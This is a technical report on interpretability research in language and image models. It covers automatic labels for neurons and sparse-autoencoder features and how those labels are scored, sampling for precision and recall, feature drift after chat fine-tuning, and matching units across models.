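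Fresh samples of the system's inputs would show the fall, but only after the new use had become common. If the new use accounts for 1% of messages and the unit fires on 1% of those, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain about one message from the new use that makes the unit fire. Yan and colleagues show that, for scores such as intersection over union, the margin of error depends on how many inputs fit the label or make the unit fire, so one such message provides almost no evidence. Relying on the label in the new use therefore requires sampling that use separately.

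New labels may not be enough if the units are features learned from older data. The Pile autoencoder had no clean feature for harmful requests, and describing its existing features better would not create one. Kissane and colleagues suggest training a new autoencoder on data from the relevant domain.

Companies also update their models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models, which have learned only to continue text, and then applied the autoencoders to the chat versions that developers made by training those models further. The old features still described the activations well, with a loss of about 7% to 9%. But when the two versions of a model processed the same text, their activations differed substantially on roughly 13% to 17% of tokens. On those tokens, the versions shared only 10% to 50% of the features active in either.

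Galichin and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of one of these models. For each version, they listed the 64 features whose activation rose most for harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. A label written for the base model could be out of date in the chat model even if the users and their questions stayed the same. An easy way to check is to run the original probe set through the updated model, because the inputs are identical and any change in a unit's responses must come from the model.

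## Automatic labels for features in large language models

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that is small by today's standards, has about 300,000 neurons. Nobody is going to label them all by hand, so in 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a newer language model, GPT-4, do the work. Most automatic labelling still follows the method of their article, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*:

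1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record how strongly the unit responds to each token.
2. Collect passages that activate the unit, usually its top examples.
3. Show these passages to a language model, along with the unit's activations, and have it write a label.
4. Give the label to a second language model, which predicts the unit's activations on a set of passages.
5. Score the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

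Bills and colleagues scored each label by the correlation between predicted and real activations, which researchers call the simulation score. The second language model works from the label alone, so it can't succeed by matching one example with another, as people may have done in the photograph quizzes.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a label that scored well (at least 0.8).

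### Features from sparse autoencoders

One possible reason was that neurons are the wrong unit to label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers turned instead to the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

Let h be the list of activations in one layer of the model for one token. An encoder turns h into a much longer list, z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, which in a common version is

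z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),

ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b. In the version that Anthropic describes in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, it minimises a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations in z:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is a feature, and a typical token activates only a few dozen.

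Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. At this scale, testing labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million features, while testing them would cost about $5,900 per million with detection, their cheaper method, and up to $187,000 with simulation.

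In detection, a language model reads a passage and uses the label to judge whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Half the passages activate the feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, median accuracy was 83% with labels for autoencoder features and 53% with labels for neurons. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 74% and 59%. Features from these autoencoders were therefore easier to label than neurons, although accuracy was 63% or less for a quarter of the Gemma autoencoder features.

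### High scores for wrong labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the 2023 neuron labels, drawn at random from the 1,700 with high simulation scores. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that fits the label and on no others.

The researchers tested this claim for two kinds of error. To check whether the neuron responded to text that fitted the label, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 fitting words or phrases and put each into a sentence. To check whether the neuron also responded to text that didn't fit, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label.

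On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the examples that fitted its label (the precision), and the label fitted 50% of the examples that activated the neuron (the recall). For a label with exactly these values, intersection over union would be

1 / (1/0.64 + 1/0.50 − 1) = 0.39.

A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

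Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. However, all the labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would hide a moderate relationship.

The simulation score missed these errors because it came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the five top examples all contain "2000". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

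1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The label would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

GPT-3.5's test sentences are synthetic and give some rare words more weight than natural inputs would. "Magenta" counts as much as "red", for example, so a label for colours could be more precise in ordinary use than these figures suggest. But "2001" and "Thursday" are ordinary inputs, and a natural sample would include them if it were much larger than ten.

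The wording of the labels can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of the labels from the 2023 project contain the phrase "related to". Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it is unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. The score of such a label depends partly on how the second language model interprets it.

### Top examples and the rest of the range

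Paulo and colleagues tested what happens when the explainer, the language model that writes the labels, is given more than the passages that activate a feature most strongly. For each of more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, they gave the explainer 40 short passages. These were either the passages with the strongest activation, a random sample of all passages that activated the feature, or a sample spread evenly over ten levels of activation.

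They scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each level, and 100 that did not. Besides detection, they used fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the feature is active on marked tokens in a passage. For a third score, they compared the label with each passage using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

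| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random selection | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Ten levels of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (label from another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The broader selections had slightly higher median scores on fuzzing and detection, but a slightly lower median embedding score. Individual features showed much larger differences.

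One feature's top examples were about buffers, and the explainer labelled it as the concept of something that separates or protects, whether in buildings, chemistry or computing. The broader selection also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Detection rose from 74% to 93% with a label that covered these. The feature seems to depend at least partly on spelling, which was not apparent from the top examples.

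The broader selection produced a worse label for another feature. The top examples were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 89%. With a random selection, the explainer missed the pattern and produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 54%.

Labels from top examples were usually narrower. They gave fewer false alarms but missed more of the passages that activated the feature weakly. A researcher who writes a label from top examples and tests it only on more top examples will not see these misses.

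Using a better explainer did not solve the problem. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer in most of these experiments. Showing Llama 40 examples instead of 10 raised the detection score from 71% to 74%, and 60 examples brought no further gain.

The scores can also differ for the same label. A feature that responds to "is" in certain sentences was labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", followed by a remark about tone. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identifies the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection, below chance, because it includes too little about the sentences in which the feature responds to that word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

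### What a random sample guarantees

If choosing examples by activation creates these problems, it might seem safer to test a label on random text. For a single label, fixed before the test, Yan and colleagues' bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. With n random tokens from deployment, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

With 1,000 tokens, this is 4.3 percentage points.

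But suppose the feature is active on one token in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 tokens will contain 0.1 active tokens on average and has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a label that fits no tokens would score 100%, and its true accuracy is 99.99%. The guarantee still holds, but accuracy is almost useless for judging the label of such a rare feature.

Sampling by activation level ensures that the test includes tokens that activate the feature. For example, a researcher might run the model on ten million tokens, sort them into groups by how strongly the feature responds, and draw 100 from each group to see how often the label fits.

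| Feature's activation | Tokens in ten million | Share that fit the label | Tokens that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Weak | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| None | 9,999,000 | 1% | 99,990 |

Weak activations are nine times as common as strong ones, so the researcher should weight the two groups by their real sizes when calculating recall. The label then covers 545 of the feature's 1,000 activations, a recall of 54.5%. Averaging the groups equally would overstate it at 72.5%.

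Reweighting changes the precision even more. A false alarm on one inactive token in 100 seems to matter little in the balanced test. But inactive tokens are so common that the label fits 100,535 tokens in total, and the feature is active on only 545 of them, about one in 185.

A test with 100 inactive tokens can't measure such a low false-alarm rate well. Even if none of the 100 fits the label, the true rate could be as high as 3%. To be reasonably sure that the precision is at least one half, the researcher would need to check about 55,000 random inactive tokens and find no false alarms.

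It is more efficient to find tokens in natural text that fit the label, draw 1,000 of them at random, and count how many activate the feature. This estimates precision to within 4.3 points. Drawing another 1,000 at random from the tokens that activate the feature, and counting how many fit the label, estimates recall with the same margin. Huang and colleagues' test has this design, except that GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences used to measure precision. This avoids a long search, but the examples no longer occur at their natural frequencies.

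Paulo and colleagues point out a related weakness in their own tests. A random inactive passage rarely contains the token a feature responds to, so it can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in a specific context. They suggest using passages that activate similar features as harder counterexamples.

Even a large corpus may contain too few inputs that activate the rarest features. In ten million tokens of web text, 30% of the features in one Gemma autoencoder were active at most 200 times, and 15% were never active. In The Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%.

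### More than one label

A single description may not fit some of these units. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives a unit several labels if its activating texts fall into different groups. The method scores each label against the unit's activations and measures how much the labels differ in meaning. One unit in GPT-2 XL received three labels: one for numbers and time periods, one for personal experiences or opinions, and one for indefinite articles before certain nouns.

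A single label for this unit would either miss much of what activates it or be so broad that it fits nearly everything. Three labels can avoid both errors, but each one adds false positives. "A" and "an" occur in most English paragraphs, so unless the third label specifies which nouns it covers, it will fit a lot of text that doesn't activate the unit. A list of labels should therefore be tested for precision, just as a single label should. Otherwise a researcher could always raise recall by adding another label.

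### Labels based on a unit's effects

Some units are hard to describe by the inputs that activate them but easy to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its label based on inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and describing all those contexts would require reproducing much of the model's computation up to that point.

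To label a feature by its effect, the researchers cut natural passages off at the first token that activated the feature. They then raised the activation artificially and listed the next tokens whose probability increased most. A language model summarised these lists in a label.

To test the label, they let the model continue other passages with and without the change, for up to eight tokens. A separate language model read the continuations and estimated how probable the label was as a description of each. The score is the average of

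log p(label | continuation with the feature raised) − log p(label | ordinary continuation).

If the label's probability rises from 1% to 4%, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough change can force the model to repeat a single word, which would be very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only under equally strong changes, measured by how far each change shifted the model's predictions.

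In a late layer of Gemma, features whose input-based labels did badly on fuzzing tended to have slightly better effect-based labels. The correlation was weak, but it means that some features that look meaningless from their top examples are just hard to describe by their inputs. Effect-based labelling found little in early layers, probably because so much computation lies between those features and the output.

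An input-based label may not reliably describe a unit's effects. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. As the model processed this prompt, they replaced the activations of neurons with number-related labels with those neurons' activations for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

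In tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, the researchers compared neurons picked by their GPT-4 labels with neurons picked at random. Exchanging the activations of the labelled neurons was hardly more effective at changing the model's answer than exchanging those of random neurons, except in tasks with numbers. Choosing neurons directly by how well their activations matched the relevant words worked much better. So the model did use neurons that respond to these words, but the labels were an unreliable way to find them. Exchanging the activation of a single neuron did not change the answer in any task.

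Effect-based labels share a weakness with feature visualisation. The passages are natural, but researchers may raise the feature's activation above any level that natural text produces, and the model may then react in ways that never occur in use. However, researchers know that the change in the feature caused the change in the output. Paulo and colleagues cite arguments that such causal evidence is more robust when the inputs change. That seems likely for features close to the output, though none of these experiments tested the labels on a different kind of text.

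### Text written to activate a neuron

Feature visualisation is difficult to apply to language. In an image, a computer can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the unit responds more. In text, it has to replace whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. A search that maximises only the unit's activation can also produce gibberish, much as an unconstrained search over images produces noise.

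A language model can avoid the search by writing text that fits a label. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model then used these descriptions to write passages that made neurons respond more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

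This is strong evidence that the labels name something that drives the neurons. The writer worked from a description, so the result can't come from copying top examples. If a snow unit had been labelled "husky", the writer would have produced passages about dogs, which would not have activated the unit. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test in living mice, using new images built from a description of a neuron's fixed and variable parts.

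But the passages show only that text matching the label is enough to produce a strong response, not what else activates the neuron. A writer given the label "years 2000 and 2001" for the neuron that responds only to "2000" could fill a passage with both years and get a very strong response. The researcher would miss the error unless they also tried a passage with only "2001". Anyone checking a label with synthetic text should test each part of the label separately, as well as looking for the highest activation.

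### Do most neurons have one main job?

The Qwen experiment was part of a wider return to studying neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations are about as sparse when described with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further and argued that most neurons in modern language models are understandable as they are.

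Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the 2023 labelling project at OpenAI. Only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by that project's most lenient measure. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

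The two projects measured different things. The older figure, 1.7%, depended on GPT-4 predicting the activations of GPT-2 XL neurons, while the newer one, 90%, is a judgement about whether the things that activate a pole belong together. The models and tools have also improved, so it's hard to say how much of the rise comes from the neurons.

The new figure also depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who looks only at strong activations would label it "Titanic", while someone who includes the weak ones might prefer "sea travel and technology of that era", and both could say that the neuron has a single job.

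Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's loss, its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations hardly matter to the model, a label based only on strong ones leaves out little that is important.

That is a better reason than convenience for using top examples, but an average over ordinary text can hide rare effects. If the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens, and those tokens had started with an average loss, their loss would nearly quadruple. There is no evidence that the increase is this concentrated, but weak activations could still matter in the unusual cases for which people most want labels.

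inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, keeping the limit of 2.9%. The share of neurons that a model needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. The number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a researcher would have a lot of labels to read to account for one prediction.

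The model that Tigges and colleagues tested is also built from experts, groups of neurons that process only the tokens a router sends them. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. If a neuron receives only computer code, its top examples will be code, whatever it computes. This may not apply to the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Inneratom-ai had not yet checked that model or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

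The Goodfire results on labels are clearly better than those of 2023. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This score is useful because it weights a wrong prediction by how much it harms the model's output.

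The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since random text is an easy comparison. Suppose the errors are split evenly, so that the label matches 95% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't. If one passage in 100 activates the neuron, only about 16% of the passages that match the label will activate it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion to Cammarata's at Anthropic, but by looking at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the name "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. A label based on inputs would have to cover both software and the Bible, and the automatic label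 for this neuron leaves out "John".

This claim differs from Cammarata's and is easier to satisfy. A neuron can respond to many unrelated things on different occasions and still satisfy it, as long as it doesn't add unrelated concepts together. Each neuron also always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its direct effect should be easier to describe than the texts that activate it. The finding supports labels based on a neuron's effects more than labels based on the texts that activate it.

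*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses such neurons to detect harmful text, selecting them by both what activates them and what they add. The neurons generally performed better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A label that combines inputs and effects can therefore be good enough to find a useful neuron even if it doesn't describe the neuron completely.

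All these figures depend on the text used to produce them. Cammarata's figures come from early audits of one model and mainly concern strong activations. Those of Tigges and colleagues come from comparisons with random passages and a large corpus, and Shone and Dunlap's come from a sample of cases. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the company had used. They proposed testing the labels on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on the instructions that developers give their models, and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

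Several of these would count as natural inputs under the strict definition. A public chatbot receives its developer's instructions at the start of almost every conversation, and people send it jailbreaks every day. Both may be scarce in a corpus of web pages and books, so a label that predicts a neuron's responses across ten billion tokens of such text could still be untested on the developer's instructions.

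## Matching units between models on shared natural inputs

Labelling a large model takes a lot of work, and developers keep releasing new ones. Researchers could reuse a label from one model if it also fitted a unit in the next, but they would first have to find the corresponding unit, if there is one. They can't find it by its number, because neuron 221 in one network is unrelated to neuron 221 in another. Researchers therefore match units by comparing their responses to the same inputs.

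### How to match two units

The researcher runs one set of inputs through both models and records every unit's activation on each input. For a unit u in one model and a unit v in the other, the correlation is

r(u, v) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the activations on input i, and ū and v̄ are the averages over all inputs.

Suppose that four photographs give u activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and give v activations of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The averages are 2 and 20, so

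r = (20 + 10 + 0 + 60) / √(14 × 600) = 0.98.

The activations of v are much larger, but correlation ignores the scale. The researcher repeats this for every pair of units. With one more unit in each model, the results might be:

| | v | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| u₂ | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Here u and v are each other's best match, so the researcher keeps the pair. The best match for u₂ is also v, but v's best match is u, so u₂ stays unmatched.

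If a unit is compared with 100,000 candidates in another model, it will correlate with some of them by chance, so the results need a chance baseline. One option is to shuffle the inputs for one model, so that its activations are paired with the other model's activations on different inputs. Another is to match units between untrained networks.

### Neurons that recur

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) matched neurons between eight image models, including three that generate pictures. They compared activations at each position in an image, so matching neurons had to respond to the same part of it. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches, and typically found around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish often shown with an angler, the concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, outlines and shading.

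Some single neurons matched even though the models had different designs and training goals. But the 1,600 probe images were generated pictures rather than photographs, because the image generator's neurons have activations only for pictures it makes.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, comparing five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens from The Pile through each model. For every neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80, compared with 0.25 for the random mixtures, would score 0.55 and count as universal.

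Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled reason for the 0.5 threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the baseline can change with model size, so the difference between the two sizes of GPT-2 is hard to interpret.

The universal neurons were usually easy to describe. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded most strongly to that letter. Others responded to the token after a comma, to a position in the text, or to topics such as medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages of training, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly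 worse.

### Larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the matching to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single best match. As models grew, the number of matched neurons R followed

R = cxᵅ,

where x is the number of neurons in a model, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. Shuffling the inputs left only 20 to 100 matches, with no steady growth. One family of image models, DINOv3, did not follow the trend, possibly because its training constrains the activations inside the network.

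The matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single feature explained them. As model size increased, the share of neurons explained by a single feature rose among matched neurons and fell among the others.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, automatically estimated how interpretable each neuron is and tested whether more interpretable neurons have better matches in other networks. In every comparison among four image networks (12 if each network is matched to each of the others), more interpretable neurons tended to have better matches. The tendency was weaker in three small language models. Zhou and Klindt also compared 58 neurons in one macaque's inferotemporal cortex with 110 in another's, using responses to 3,200 natural images. The correlations between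 interpretability and match quality were 0.14 and 0.16, depending on which monkey's neurons were matched to the other's, and neither was statistically significant.

A neuron that is easy to label is more likely to have a counterpart in another artificial network, but the evidence is too weak to say whether this also holds for brains. Most neurons in large models have no close counterpart, so even a perfect label for one of them could not be transferred to a neuron in another model.

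### The same subspace without the same units

Two models can hold the same information without having any matching units. Suppose that the amounts of snow, s, and grass, g, vary independently and equally strongly across a set of pictures. Model A has one unit for s and another for g. Model B has units for

(s + g)/√2 and (s − g)/√2.

Every unit in A has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in B, but adding B's two activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly s. The label "snow" fits a unit in A and a direction in B, but no single unit in B.

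Three claims about matching units are easy to confuse. "The same units recur" means that individual units in both models respond alike. "The same subspace recurs" means only that one model's activations can be calculated as weighted sums of the other's. "The same label fits" means that a description written for one unit predicts the responses of another. A broad label can fit even when units don't match. "Computer code" describes both a neuron for Python and a neuron for JavaScript, though the two rarely fire together.

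More evidence supports shared subspaces than shared units. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2016 that independently trained image networks shared low-dimensional subspaces, but not the individual directions within them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 overview, describes similar representations across networks with different starting weights, sizes and designs, and suggests that the similarity may come from structure in the data. If so, networks could also share any misleading correlations in the data.

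When a subspace recurs, a researcher can carry a whole direction from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using prompts without labels. They then carried over a "correctness direction", which is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and used it to choose answers in two tests. They measured how much of the benefit of the second model's own direction survived:

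recovery = (accuracy with carried direction − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with own direction − accuracy with none).

| Inputs used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC (science questions) | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy of a carried sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | Below zero | 15% | 57.5% |

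The second model's own sentiment direction had an accuracy of 89.5%, so the mapping lost no accuracy when task prompts were included. The 16% for ARC is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

The ordinary prompts already included 600 ARC questions but no answers, and the correctness direction depends on activations for a question followed by an answer. The map needed inputs that varied in what the direction measures, as well as text on the right subject. Similarly, a map fitted only to pictures where snow and huskies always appear together could turn "snow" in one model into "husky" in another without making any errors on those pictures.

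### Features that depend on the random start

The features a sparse autoencoder finds can depend on its random start, even though it looks for the directions that matter rather than relying on neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random start. They matched the features one to one by the similarity of their weights, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

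Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. They also trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap.

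Unlike matching by activations, matching by weights does not depend on the probe set, because two features in the same model with nearly identical weights will respond alike to any input. But this method can't compare two different models directly, because their activations have no common coordinates.

Paulo and Belrose also labelled the features of two autoencoders automatically. These four pairs are among their examples, with a detection score for each label:

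| Similarity of weights | Label in one autoencoder | Label in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs marking proportions (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words (0.56) |

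The researchers picked these pairs to illustrate the contrast, so the table doesn't show how often labels agree. In some of its examples, a label predicts a feature's responses well even though the feature disappears when the autoencoder is retrained. Features that recurred in more autoencoders had better labels on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good labels.

The unmatched features may still belong to a stable subspace. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which features that rarely matched were concentrated in subspaces that did recur. An autoencoder may learn the same subspace each time but divide it into different features.

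### Learning the features jointly

Another option is to train one set of features for several models at once, so no matching is needed afterwards. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. Universal Sparse Autoencoders, an early version for image models, picks one model at random at each training step and uses its features to reconstruct the activations of all the models. *SPARC* (2025) instead makes all the models activate the same features for each input.

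Some of this agreement may come from the training rather than the models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained shared features for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In half of the training steps, only one model determined which features were active, so that the selection would also work for each model alone. SPARC's features correlated more strongly between models than SharedSAE's when the models determined the active features jointly, but less strongly when each model did so alone. This suggests that joint selection had created part of SPARC's agreement.

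When features were selected separately for each model, the shared features explained 96.6% as much variance in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. The shared features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features learned separately and then matched.

Ognev and colleagues also wrote one label for each shared feature and scored it on each model's activations. The scores were comparable to those of labels for separate autoencoders. This is good evidence that a label can fit several models, and training did not reward features for having similar labels. But the comparison covered only labels that had already passed a strict clarity test in the given model, so it does not show what share of all labels would transfer.

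*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that these methods align features only by number, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. Joint training also does not separate features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

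### How a snow unit can match a husky unit

Suppose that model A has a unit that detects snow, model B has one that detects huskies, and each unit is either on or off. On the 1,000 deployment pictures from the earlier example, their correlation is 0.98, the same as between the snow unit and the label "husky". The pair would easily pass a chance baseline, because the correlation is real. Even if model B had its own snow unit, the matching could pick the husky unit instead. If B's snow unit missed five of the 100 snowy pictures and made no other errors, its correlation with A's snow unit would be 0.97, slightly lower than the husky unit's. On the balanced set, the correlation with A's snow unit would be about 0.95 for B's snow unit and zero for the husky unit.

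Keeping only mutual best matches helps if model A also has a husky unit, because B's husky unit would match that one better. The researcher would then reject the false pair, but would also wrongly conclude that A's snow unit has no counterpart in B. If A has no husky unit, the false pair can remain. Checking the label on natural inputs would hardly reveal the mistake either, because "snow" fits B's husky unit on nearly all of them.

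Something similar may happen within real models. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons often had near-duplicates in the same network. One explanation they suggest is that these neurons respond alike to common features but differ on rarer ones. Few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that several neurons compute independent estimates of the same thing.

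Synthetic images can help to decide between possible labels. *Rosetta Neurons* examined a matched pair of units that could have been labelled "hat" or "red". Starting from several random points, it searched a generator's possible images for ones that reproduced the pair's activation pattern. The results suggested that the pair responded to red. This is one example, and the generator could produce only images like those it had learned to make.

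### A label tested on new data

Dravid and colleagues' 2026 study includes a stricter test of a label. A language model labelled neurons in Pythia-6.9B using their top examples from The Pile. The researchers then chose two neurons from the same layer whose labels mentioned JavaScript, one with a match in the language model OPT-6.7B and one without. For each neuron, they ranked the functions in CodeSearchNet, a collection covering six programming languages, by average activation. They selected functions from the top of the ranking until they had as much text as the collection contains in JavaScript.

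The matched neuron responded to nearly all the JavaScript functions and little else, with an F1 score of 0.98. The unmatched neuron scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, because it also responded to PHP and other web code. From the labels alone, a researcher would have had little reason to prefer either neuron.

Finding a match in another model may therefore be a useful check on a label, but the test covered only one neuron of each kind. It showed that the label carried over to a new collection, but not whether it would carry over to another model, because the researchers did not run the search with the matching neuron in OPT.

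### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies, nor any other found for this report, compares how well labels made from natural and synthetic inputs transfer between models. The closest evidence is about matching units, not labelling them. Dravid and colleagues matched units between two image models twice, once with real images and once with images from a generator. The generated images gave about 93% as many matches, and the overlap (pairs found both times divided by pairs found either time) was roughly 0.8. This implies that about 86% of the pairs found with real images also appeared with generated ones. However, the generator imitated ordinary pictures and was not used to make images that activate a unit as strongly as possible.

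A direct test could use two image networks trained on different photographs:

1. Match their units on a mixture of ordinary photographs and edited ones that separate features which usually occur together. Photographs alone could produce false pairs like the snow and husky units.
2. Label each matched unit in the first network twice, once from photographs at several levels of activation and once from optimised images. Use the same number of images, the same annotators and the same limit on length.
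3. Fix the labels, then use them to predict the responses of the original unit and its partner in the second network.
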